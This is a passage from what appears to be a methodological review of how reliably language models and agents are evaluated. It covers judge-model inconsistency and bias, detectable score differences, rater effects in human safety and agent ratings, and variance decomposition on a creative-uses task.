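Adding prompts averages out both the judge's inconsistency and the luck of which prompts are in the study, whereas scoring the same responses again reduces only the inconsistency. That inconsistency can be large. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two older judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score the same responses 50 times, and 45% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs, so a score of 9 rather than 8 for a single response means very little.

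### The smallest detectable difference

Reliability describes how well a study can rank a whole group of systems. For comparing two systems, the minimum detectable difference is more useful. It is the smallest gap that a study can detect above noise. In the invented study, it is 0.51 points with three judges and 30 prompts. By Anand's formula, it would rise to 0.78 with one judge and the same number of prompts, and would still be 0.62 with one judge and unlimited prompts.

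The name is slightly misleading. If the true gap is exactly this size, noise will push the observed gap below the threshold half the time, so the study has a statistical power of only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be about 1.43 times as large.

With one judge and 30 prompts, Anand's minimum detectable differences ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale. With each benchmark's normal number of prompts, the range was 0.41 to 1.24, and with unlimited prompts it would be 0.40 to 1.09. The largest differences were for Anand's selected prompts, partly because systems' scores were much more spread out on them. Relative to the spread of scores on each benchmark, MT-Bench had the largest minimum detectable difference.

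Anand sampled papers from 2024 to 2026 to compare these figures with the improvements researchers report, and found 60 whose results could be converted to a 0-to-5 scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points. The best comparison is with the 17 papers that used MT-Bench, because Anand had measured that benchmark directly. Their median improvement was 0.17 points, and all 17 reported improvements smaller than 0.54 points, the minimum detectable difference for MT-Bench's 80 prompts. Most of the other papers used their own benchmarks, which may be more or less precise.

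The figure of 0.54 is based on all nine judges, including the weak and outdated ones. For the six current judges, the limit is 0.798, which would imply a minimum detectable difference of about 0.4 if only v_sr changed. That is still more than twice the median MT-Bench improvement.

An improvement below the threshold may still be real. The formula describes two systems drawn at random from the whole group, whereas a paper may compare a model with a modified version of itself. Two versions of one model probably do well on many of the same prompts and appeal to the same judges, so the noise in the gap between them should be smaller. Researchers would have to measure that noise for their own pair of systems to know. Fewer than one in four of the papers that Anand examined even reported whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

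### Few systems and similar systems

The variance between systems, v_s, is the least certain part of any reliability estimate, because a study estimates it from a small number of system means, however many ratings it has. For normally distributed data, the standard error of a variance estimate is roughly √(2/d) times the variance, where d is the number of degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information. Anand's 42 systems provide 41 degrees of freedom for v_s, so the standard error is at least 22% of v_s. The residual variance on MT-Bench has more than 13,000 degrees of freedom, so its standard error is only about 1%.

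A study with six systems estimates reliability much less precisely than one with 42. For an estimated reliability of 0.75, the 95% interval would run from 0.36 to 0.96 with six systems and from 0.63 to 0.85 with 42, even if the error variance were known exactly. The minimum detectable difference avoids this problem because it does not depend on v_s, but estimating it well still requires enough judges to estimate v_sr.

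Ecologists face the same difficulty when they study only a few populations of animals or plants. In simulations, *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion* found that increasing the number of populations from 3 to 20 made estimates much more precise, even when the total number of observations stayed the same. Researchers have not agreed on a minimum number of groups. According to *Fixed or random?*, rules of thumb range from five to eight groups in ecology to 30 to 50 in sociology, and none appears to rest on a systematic analysis of error rates and power.

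The choice of systems also affects v_s. Anand's 42 systems ranged from old models to new ones, but people choosing a chatbot mostly compare the best current models. When Anand kept only ten frontier models, the share of variance in MT-Bench scores due to differences between systems fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. If judges disagreed as much as before, the nine-judge limit would fall from 0.60 to about 0.48. Arena-Hard still separated the frontier systems much better, with differences between them accounting for 15.7% of the variance.

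Rankings at the top were close to random. Neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by only about 0.01 points on average, and a single judge would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. Using three judges barely helped. Reporting a tie would be more informative for differences this small.

### A better template, and scoring in pairs

Anand's general instruction to give an overall score from 0 to 5 was an unusually weak way of using judges. MT-Bench's own scoring template uses a scale from 1 to 10 and includes reference answers for questions on mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges, switching to this template raised the limit from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8, with 30 prompts, from 18 to 3. The switch therefore helped MT-Bench about as much as removing the three doubtful judges,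 at no extra cost per judgment. The experiment changed the scale and the reference answers together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

Asking judges to compare responses had a larger effect. Anand had four judges compare responses from 12 systems with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts and choose the better one in each pair. The judges saw each pair in both orders. Removing incomplete data left 11 systems, for which the limit with one judge was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). Without the oldest models, the limit was still at least 0.954. The judges disagreed far less about which response was better than about what score to give.

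Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 also normally compare each system with a single baseline. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that this avoids comparing every pair of systems, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. They add that researchers have paid little attention to how the choice of baseline affects reliability. Anand tested only one baseline, so a much stronger or weaker one might give a different limit.

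Pairwise comparisons may fail to detect small differences even when the limit is near 1. Anand's systems won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons, and systems that differ so much are easy to rank. With one judge and 500 prompts, the minimum detectable difference was 10.1 percentage points. Anand found 53 improvements in win rate in published papers, and 37 of them were too small to detect with one judge.

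Anand attributes this mainly to the difficulty of measuring a small difference in win rates with a few hundred prompts. The variance components suggest a different explanation. With v_sr at 0.0011, unlimited prompts would reduce the minimum detectable difference only to about 9.2 points, whereas adding a second judge reduces it to 7.5 with 500 prompts. The judges' leanings are small compared with the differences between these systems, but they are not small compared with a typical claimed improvement of 7 points. (With 11 systems and four judges, the estimate of v_sr is itself rough.)

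Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so always putting every system first would not cancel it out. Only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled for order.

Other studies confirm that order matters but disagree about its direction. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found that judgments on MT-Bench favoured the second response. For two evenly matched systems, their estimate of −0.165 on the log-odds scale amounts to about 8 points, almost the same size as Anand's but in the opposite direction. (The printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero but is not centred on the estimate, so the upper end is probably missing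 a minus sign.) They also estimated that sensitivity to position varies considerably between judges, so a correction based on one judge may make another's bias worse.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adopts this remedy after finding that swapping the order in 1,120 pairs of answers led to inconsistent verdicts in 25% to 76% of them, depending on the judge. Some of that inconsistency may be random rather than a preference for one position, but averaging the two verdicts reduces both. Averaging does not remove a preference for longer responses or for models from the judge's own developer, both of which Katoch and colleagues also found.

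Scoring responses separately does not avoid all order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a judge given a list of possible scores, each with a description, tends to favour scores at particular places in the list. Averaging scores over a few different orders of the list reduced the resulting error for most of the models tested.

Separate scoring seems less vulnerable to superficial style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of MT-Bench responses and rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched its preference in about 35% of pairs when it compared the responses directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. When two responses followed their instructions equally well, separate scores tied at least 85% of the time, while direct comparisons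 produced ties at most 7% of the time, even though the instructions allowed them. A judge that gives most responses the same score may also miss real differences, so the lower rate of switching is not entirely an advantage.

These results complicate Anand's case for pairwise comparison, because v_sr measures only disagreement between judges. If all the judges prefer confident writing, they will agree, and that preference will count as part of v_s. On the public benchmarks, response length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems in Anand's single-response scores. Anand also tested judges on the SummEval summaries described in the previous section. Averaging over nine judges and 50 texts, instead of one judge and 10 texts, raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96 but raised Kendall's correlation with expert rankings only from 0.60 to 0.71.

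### Models and software on agent leaderboards

Anand's 42 systems were 14 models run with different prompt configurations. On MT-Bench, more than half the variance between the systems came from differences between configurations of the same model. When Anand ranked the 14 models instead of the 42 systems, the nine-judge limit fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

Hardy and colleagues found a similar problem on leaderboards for AI agents, where each model works through a scaffold. They analysed nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Each attempt simply succeeds or fails. Scaffolds take the place of judges here, because a model that happens to suit a scaffold will keep that advantage on task after task. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

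v_m / (v_m + v_ma/a)

where v_m is the variance between models, v_ma is the variance from models that suit particular scaffolds, and a is the number of scaffolds.

Rankings of models alone were much less reliable than rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs, and even adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test that already had 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

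These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on Online-Mind2Web. Their estimate was 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. USACO, a set of programming contest problems, had 13 models but only 14 model-scaffold pairs, so the data contain almost no direct evidence about how well each model suits each scaffold.

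Pooling benchmarks helped more than adding tasks. If the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general, a model's particular strength on one benchmark counts as noise, and adding more tasks from that benchmark will not average it out. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost about $8,100, whereas running all nine in full costs more than $47,000. This does not apply to a developer who only needs a coding agent, because the ranking should then reflect a model's particular strength at coding.

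Hardy and colleagues tested their pooled estimates against four outside benchmarks. The estimates agreed better with the outside rankings than simple average scores did, with a mean Kendall's correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the comparisons involved only 6 to 20 models each and none of the four improvements was clearly distinguishable from chance.

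### Comparing two named systems

Researchers who only want to compare two systems can often reduce the noise with much less effort. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems that a model either solves or fails. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/164), or about 4 percentage points. If an analyst treats two such models' scores as independent, the scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Wang compares this with two improvements: pairing the models' results question by question, and averaging several answers to each question.

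| Analysis | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging work so well together because they remove different kinds of noise. About half the variance in the unpaired difference comes from some questions being much harder than others. Models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question cancels most of this variance. Nearly all the rest comes from luck, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, and averaging over repeated attempts reduces it. Removing either half alone reduces the smallest detectable difference only by a factor of √2, from 11 points to 8. After both steps, most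 of the remaining variance comes from questions that consistently favour one model.

The formulas predate Wang's work. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already recommended both steps, and Wang's contribution was to measure how much they help across many benchmarks and pairs of models. Miller also shows how quickly the benefit of repeated answers shrinks. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of one model's score by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

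Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, also makes answers more consistent and takes less compute than sampling repeated answers. Miller advises against this. In an example with true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero turns a 60% chance of a correct answer into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure. Scores then differ more from question to question, which triples the variance that repeated answers cannot remove. The model may also behave differently from the one people use.

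The benefits can be even greater when two systems are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, not quite significant. Averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from each run raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

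Wang's rule of thumb for published results is that when two models of similar accuracy each answer every question once, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. If both models solve about half of 500 questions, a difference of less than about 4.4 percentage points is therefore not significant.

The rule assumes that questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and Miller found that its standard error tripled after allowing for the similarity between questions on the same passage. Wang's calculations do not include this correction.

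Wang's evidence also comes only from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may differ for ratings of warmth or honesty. Ratings depend on the judge too, and neither averaging repeated responses nor pairing removes a judge's bias toward one system.

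## Human raters of chatbots and agents

People who rate AI behaviour differ in how strict they are and in what they object to, much as model judges do. Most published sets of human ratings contain only three to five ratings per response and do not record who gave which, so these differences are hard to study. Two studies from 2026 used data that record who gave each rating, one with safety ratings of chatbot conversations and the other with ratings of a single job-interviewing agent over five months. In both, a rater's habits carried over from one response to the next, so a hundred ratings from one person were much less informative than a hundred from different people.

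### Safety ratings of 350 conversations

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The 123 raters, all in the United States, each judged the chatbot's last response in every conversation. They answered 16 questions about it, such as whether it could directly lead to serious harm or contained misinformation. A rater's overall rating was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any question, and "unsure" if they answered "unsure" to at least one and yes to none.

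Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters from their results for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 raters gave 36,400 overall ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

The conversations all came from one project's chatbot, so the data cannot show whether one chatbot is safer than another. The data are more useful for testing AI systems that label conversations as safe or unsafe, because researchers can compare a system's labels with those of a large and varied group of people.

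### Resampling raters as well as conversations

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used DICES to ask how many ratings it takes to tell a good labelling system from a somewhat worse one. They simulated both systems by repeating these steps 1,000 times:

1. Draw some conversations and some of their ratings at random, to serve as the human standard.
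2. For the same conversations, draw raters again and treat their ratings as the output of system A. This makes A an ideal system, because its labels come from the same people as the standard.
3. Produce the output of system B in the same way, but then alter a fraction of the ratings at random (30% in the main results).
4. Measure how closely each system matches the standard, and record the difference.

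They also ran a version that shuffled the ratings of A and B together, so that neither system was better. The p-value is the share of differences in the shuffled version that exceed those in the original. Since A really is better, the p-value should approach zero as the number of ratings grows.

The results depend on how the simulation draws raters. Pandita and colleagues compared three schemes, all of which can draw the same person or conversation more than once.

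| Scheme | Drawing conversations | Drawing raters |
|---|---|---|
| Same panel throughout | At random from the whole data set | One panel, which rates every conversation |
| New panel each time | At random from the whole data set | A new panel for each conversation, from the people who rated it |
| One panel per batch | Some batches at random, then conversations within each batch | One panel for each batch, from the people who rated that batch |

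Suppose the simulation draws 125 conversations with 40 ratings each, or 5,000 ratings. With the same panel throughout, the ratings come from about 34 different people, since some of the 40 draws pick the same person twice. If these people happen to be strict, they are strict about all 125 conversations. With a new panel each time, nearly all 123 people take part and each gives about 41 ratings, so strict and lenient raters almost cancel out. The new-panel scheme therefore uses real ratings but doesn't account for which ratings of different conversations came from the same person.

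The difference can be large. If the share of conversations that raters call unsafe had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across raters, the average strictness of a panel of 40 would vary by 20/√40, or 3.2 points, from one panel to the next. With new panels, it would vary by 20/√5,000, or 0.3 points. These differences in strictness do not cancel when the simulation compares A with B, because each system has its own panel.

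Ignoring rater identity made the p-values too small. Pandita and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of conversations for which a system's most common label matched the most common human label. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 with new panels and 0.045 with the same panel throughout. The choice of panel mattered more when B was harder to distinguish from A, with 20% of its ratings altered instead of 30%. New panels then gave a significant difference in accuracy at 25,000 ratings, but the same panel throughout gave no significant difference even at 50,000, the largest number tested.

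The smaller p-values are wrong for DICES because the same people rated every conversation, though they would be about right for a study that recruited different raters for each one. Both sets of p-values are somewhat too low. For each total number of ratings, Pandita and colleagues tried up to 15 ways of dividing the ratings between conversations and raters, and reported the division with the lowest p-value. A researcher who has to choose the division in advance may get a higher one.

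Many crowdsourcing projects use several panels of raters, but not a new one for each item. In a data set of 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, raters worked through batches of 20 comments, and each comment had five raters. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The number needed rose by the same amount for three other measures, and from 500 to 1,000 for another three.

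This is a milder form of pseudo-replication. With one rating per comment, 500 ratings drawn in batches come from only about 25 people. If a fifth of the variance in ratings came from differences in strictness between people, 20 ratings from one person would estimate average toxicity only as precisely as about four ratings from different people (20/(1 + 19 × 0.2)). The exact size of the increase is uncertain because Pandita and colleagues tested only a few totals, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. A rise from 500 to 2,500 could mean that the number of ratings actually needed grew by anything from two to ten times.

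The simulated system B also makes its mistakes at random. A real system might instead consistently miss one kind of harm, and detecting that could take far more or fewer ratings.

### Many raters or many conversations

In earlier work, the same group treated raters as anonymous and asked how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated numerical ratings by giving each item its own average and spread. It found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures, and that as many as 100 per item could be better than spreading the same total over more items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to categories such as safe and unsafe. On every data set, 1,000 ratings or fewer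 in total were enough for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item.

The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depends on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items for testing whether a system agrees with the majority, and more raters per item for testing whether it reflects the range of opinion.

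For example, suppose that 30% of people would call a conversation unsafe. Of the labels each system gives it, 30% of system A's are "unsafe" and 36% of system B's are. The most common label is "safe" for the people and for both systems, so accuracy cannot distinguish A from B on this conversation, however many people rate it. Accuracy can distinguish them only on conversations where opinion is more evenly divided, and finding enough of these takes more conversations.

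A measure that compares the shares themselves can distinguish A from B, but only with many ratings. With five ratings each from the people and the two systems, chance alone produces large differences, so A's share would differ from the human share by 0.22 on average and B's by 0.23. With 100 ratings each, the averages would be about 0.05 and 0.07. This helps explain why, in the DICES simulations, a measure based on shares needed only 1,000 ratings but worked best with 100 raters per conversation.

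The recommendation for accuracy does not always hold. In the later simulations, accuracy worked best with one rating per item on the toxicity data but with 40 on DICES. One reason may be that each toxicity comment has only five real raters, so drawing 40 ratings mostly repeats the same opinions. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of the DICES raters, the p-values behaved much like those for the toxicity data. Data with five raters per item therefore cannot show how useful a panel of 40 would be.

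*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) instead recommends collecting one rating per document. With a fixed number of ratings, this consistently produced more stable rankings of systems than collecting two ratings each for half as many documents.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because ranking systems by their average ratings is a different task from describing the range of opinion on each item. According to the error variance formula, comparisons of averages have less error when a fixed number of ratings is spread over more prompts, provided that the study does not end up relying on one or two raters with strong leanings. This usually applies to studies of average warmth or honesty, but a study of whether a system reflects human disagreement needs many raters per prompt.

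### What a majority vote discards

A majority vote of 104 raters gives a conversation the same label whether 53 of them or all of them call it safe. It also discards who disagreed, which matters when disagreement is related to the groups raters belong to.

Aroyo and colleagues recruited 104 raters from several racial and ethnic groups and age groups, including 23 Black raters. Suppose that 20 of the Black raters and 21 of the other 81 raters called a response unsafe. The majority label would be "safe", by 63 votes to 41. A system that also labelled the response safe would count as correct, even though nearly all the Black raters disagreed with it. Adding more raters in the same proportions would only make the majority label more certain. Reporting that 39% of raters called the response unsafe would show that they were divided, but not that they were divided by group.

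The actual votes often differed from the judgments of safety experts. A single expert rated each conversation, and a pool of five others checked the rating. The experts and the majority disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. The experts may have been following stricter rules, so the majority was not necessarily wrong, but the disagreement shows that the labels depend heavily on requiring half the raters to object. A majority vote would label a response safe even if a third of people considered it unsafe, and a developer might reasonably want to look into such a response.

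Which group of raters agrees most among themselves depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed significantly more than other groups on a standard measure of inter-rater reliability. White raters agreed more than other groups, and multiracial raters less, when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. The two measures can differ because raters who call nearly everything safe will often give the same answer, even if they disagree about which conversations are unsafe.

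The groups were also small, with 13 to 25 people in each. If a third of multiracial people would call a particular response unsafe, the share among 13 raters would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. Averaging over 350 conversations helps to describe these 13 people more precisely, but a claim about multiracial Americans in general would still be based on only 13 people. A claim about a kind of AI system is similarly limited by the number of systems.

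Raters can disagree because their opinions sincerely differ, but Aroyo and colleagues note that careless raters and badly designed questions can also cause disagreement. Researchers can investigate the cause only if they keep the individual ratings rather than just the majority label.

### One agent and a changing set of raters

Rater identity can matter even more when the raters change during a study. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, studies Zara, an agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, three people rated recordings of 2,611 real interviews, which came in 14 batches roughly two weeks apart.

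The raters used a checklist covering nine aspects of the agent's behaviour, including how long it took to reply, how the conversation was structured and whether the video froze. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index, expressed in standard deviations. The raters also flagged critical failures, such as dropped sessions.

Rater A worked alone until 21 May, when rater B joined and began scoring roughly half of each fortnightly batch. Rater C scored only 47 interview recordings, all in one batch. Batch explained 1.4% of the variance in the index. Adding the rater's identity raised this to 16.2%, so the rater was a much better predictor of an interview's score than the batch.

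Most of the remaining variance came from differences between individual interviews and from inconsistent scoring, which largely average out. With about 190 recordings in a typical batch, they give the batch average a standard error of only about 0.07. A difference between raters does not average out in this way. Within the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's on average. On A's scale, and ignoring C, the raw average of a batch is therefore

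raw average = agent's level − 0.79 × share of recordings scored by B

plus some noise. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the average by 0.34. If the agent had not changed at all since early May, when A was the only rater, its raw average would have appeared to fall by 0.34.

The agent seems to have improved, but anyone looking only at the raw scores would have concluded that it was not improving. Between the batches of 9 May and 10 August, the index adjusted for raters rose by 0.48, while the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the adjusted index rose by 0.102 standard deviations per month and the raw average by 0.002.

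### Why one correction per rater is not enough

Adding 0.79 to all of B's scores would roughly correct the index, but not the separate aspects. B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower. After the correction, B's latency scores would still be 0.61 too low on A's scale, and the structure scores would be 0.66 too high. Engineers who worked on the lowest-scoring aspect might then try to fix a latency problem that came mostly from the rater.

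The two raters differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed closely about events, such as whether the video froze. B flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often than A in the same batches, so it would be misleading to describe B simply as a strict rater.

The gap between the raters also changed over time. In the nine batches that both scored, B's average index was between 0.53 and 0.90 lower than A's, a wider range than chance would easily explain (p = 0.015). When B scores half a batch, a change of 0.37 in the gap moves the batch average by about 0.18, almost as much as the agent typically varied between batches (0.20). Zhang and Esposito therefore rely on their adjustment to estimate trends over several months, but not to estimate the level of any single batch.

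Model judges have the same problem. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models fill in a ten-question survey about hate speech in social media comments. They analysed the answers with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard way of separating a rater's severity from the properties of whatever is being rated. For each answer k on a scale,

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for answer k

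where p_k is the probability that the rater chooses answer k, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower answer. A severe rater in this model is one who needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful.

The equation assumes that each rater has a single severity, which was false for rater B and for the language models. Compared with people, the language models were especially unlikely to rate a comment as dehumanising its target or calling for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol found such differences by checking where the answers did not fit the equation, so the equation can still be useful when its assumption is wrong.

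Across 33 language models, those with higher scores on a general intelligence index also tended to rate more severely, with a correlation of 0.52. Replacing an old judge with a more capable one may therefore shift every score. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each new version of a model judge as a new rater.

### Overlapping assignments

Zhang and Esposito could separate the raters' effect on the scores from the agent's only because the raters scored some of the same batches. When A and B score the same batch, they are rating the same agent, so a difference between their averages reflects the raters. A also scored every other batch, so A's scores can be used to compare all the batches on one scale.

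If A had left when B arrived, a drop in scores could have meant a worse agent or a stricter rater, and no calculation could have separated the two. A single batch scored by both raters would have been enough to separate them roughly. Raters can also be linked indirectly: if A and B share one batch, and B and C share another, A's scores can be compared with C's, although each link adds some error.

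In this study, raters A and B scored different recordings from each batch. The adjustment therefore assumes that neither rater tended to get harder interviews. If one did, the difference in difficulty would look like a difference in strictness. Having two people score some of the same recordings avoids this assumption. Zhang and Esposito recommend this overlap for a fraction of every batch. They also recommend keeping at least one rater on all batches and estimating the raters' differences before reporting any trend.

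Overlap cannot detect a change in standards that all the raters share. When Zhang and Esposito used only A's scores, which need no adjustment, the index rose by 0.124 per month. That rise agrees with the main result, but it would also happen if A had gradually become more lenient and B had followed.

The timing gives some reason for caution. The largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, just after B joined and seven weeks after the last update to the agent. Zhang and Esposito suggest a delayed effect of that update, an unrecorded change to the agent or a change in the candidates. A might also have become more lenient after B joined. Having A rescore some old recordings without knowing their dates could test this.

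### Fourteen batches of one agent

The study compares a single agent with itself at different times, so the number of batches limits its conclusions, as the number of systems does in other studies. After an update in April, the index was 0.20 higher in the next two batches than in the previous two. A test that treats the recordings as independent gives p = 0.008, but one that allows for the similarity of recordings within a batch gives p = 0.29. Zhang and Esposito do not rely on either figure, because no test is reliable with four batches.

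The upward trend in the index has better support, since it uses all 13 complete batches. A test suited to small numbers of batches gives p = 0.002. The evidence on critical failures is weaker (p = 0.19), partly because a straight line fits them poorly. Their adjusted rate rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% by August. The April update therefore coincided with a better average score and more critical failures.

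Even a clear trend may not be due to the agent alone. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but only 44% for those posted in August, and it is unclear from the study whether this affected the interviews. Support tickets are a useful check because they do not depend on the raters. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% per month relative to tickets about technical issues, which supports the conclusion that the agent improved but does not show why.

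An evaluation also becomes less informative as the agent changes. Zhang and Esposito estimate that about five weeks after the last batch, the uncertainty about the agent's level would be as large as the 0.20 change seen around the April update. The 95% interval is wide, from one to 21 weeks, because the estimate comes from only 14 batches and depends heavily on the unexplained jump in late May.

The checklist missed at least one serious problem. On a test version of the agent, raters' overall impressions fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 between spring and early summer, while the scores for the nine aspects barely changed. One rater, who clearly thought something had gone wrong, scored almost all of these recordings, so there is little evidence of whether others would have agreed.

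## Creative tasks analysed without averaging

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, from January 2026, is a good example of a mixed-effects analysis, which uses individual scores instead of averages. It includes enough repeated responses to separate a system's lasting tendencies from chance variation between responses. It measures two outcomes, which had very different sources of variation.

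### Twelve systems and a plastic bottle

Jennifer Haase and her colleagues asked 12 language models for uses for a plastic bottle, a version of a long-established creativity test called the Alternate Uses Task. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 responses from each model to each wording, 12,000 in all. One wording was a plain request. Five used common prompting techniques, such as giving an example or telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. The other four made minor changes, such as adding spelling mistakes.

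An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5. A response's originality score was the average of its ideas' ratings, and its fluency score was the number of ideas. The researchers excluded 130 responses because the scoring service timed out on them.

| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| System | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| System-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
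| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The fluency interaction is the remainder after subtracting the other three shares. Changing the prompt greatly affected the originality of the ideas but had little effect on their number. None of the prompts asked for a particular number of ideas.

A design can therefore be adequate for one outcome and poor for the other. Take a researcher who wants to know which prompts work best for language models in general. The prompts are now the things being compared, and the systems are a source of error. With k systems and n responses from each system to each prompt,

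reliability = v_p / (v_p + v_sp/k + v_e/(k × n))

where v_p is the variance between prompts, v_sp is the interaction variance and v_e is the variance from repeated sampling. The shares in the table give these results:

| Design for comparing prompts | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| One system, one response to each prompt | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| One system, 100 responses to each prompt | 0.75 | 0.27 |
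| 12 systems, one response each to each prompt | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 12 systems, 100 responses each to each prompt | 0.97 | 0.82 |

One response from each of the 12 systems is enough to rank the prompts on originality but not on fluency. The same data would be enough to rank the systems on both outcomes, with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.92.

The share of variance attributed to prompts also depends on which prompts were in the study. Three had especially strong instructions to be unusual: the "most creative person" prompt, one with an instruction to avoid generic ideas, and one with an instruction to be bold and weird. Without these three, the variance between the prompts' average originality scores falls by about 86%. Every prompt was about a plastic bottle, so the study cannot measure how much scores would vary between creative tasks.

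### What each term absorbs

The equation behind the variance shares is

y_spr = μ + S_s + P_p + (SP)_sp + e_spr

where y_spr is the score of response r from system s to prompt p, and μ is the overall average. S_s is how far the system tends to score above or below that average, and P_p is the same for the prompt. Statisticians call these effects crossed, because every system responds to every prompt. The interaction, (SP)_sp, absorbs whatever is particular to one system on one prompt, and e_spr absorbs the differences between repeated responses. The model treats each kind of effect as a random draw from a normal distribution and estimates the variance of that distribution.

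Grok 4.1's response to the "most creative person" prompt shows how the terms add up. Average originality was 3.62 overall, 3.72 for Grok and 3.89 for this prompt, so Grok's effect is 0.10 and the prompt's is 0.27. Adding both effects to the overall average predicts a score of 3.99. Grok averaged 4.39 on this prompt, and the remaining +0.40 is the interaction. Llama 3.3 70B's interaction with the same prompt is −0.21. Grok ranks third when scores are averaged over prompts, but it came first on this prompt and 11th on one that asked systems to think step by step.

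With only one scorer, the analysis has no term for the scorer's preferences, so it counts them as differences between systems. Longer ideas tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.35 between length and score. After an adjustment for length, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the longest ideas, stayed first, but Qwen 3 235B Thinking moved up to third.

The equation also assumes that repeated responses vary equally for every system, but for fluency the systems differed greatly. On one prompt, the number of ideas from GPT 5.1 had a standard deviation of 188, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's never exceeded 3 on any prompt. GPT 5.1 accounts for about 61% of the repeated-sampling variance in fluency, and two Qwen systems account for most of the rest. The 33.7% in the table therefore doesn't describe a typical system. Haase and her colleagues acknowledge that a model designed for counts would suit fluency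 better.

### Shrinkage

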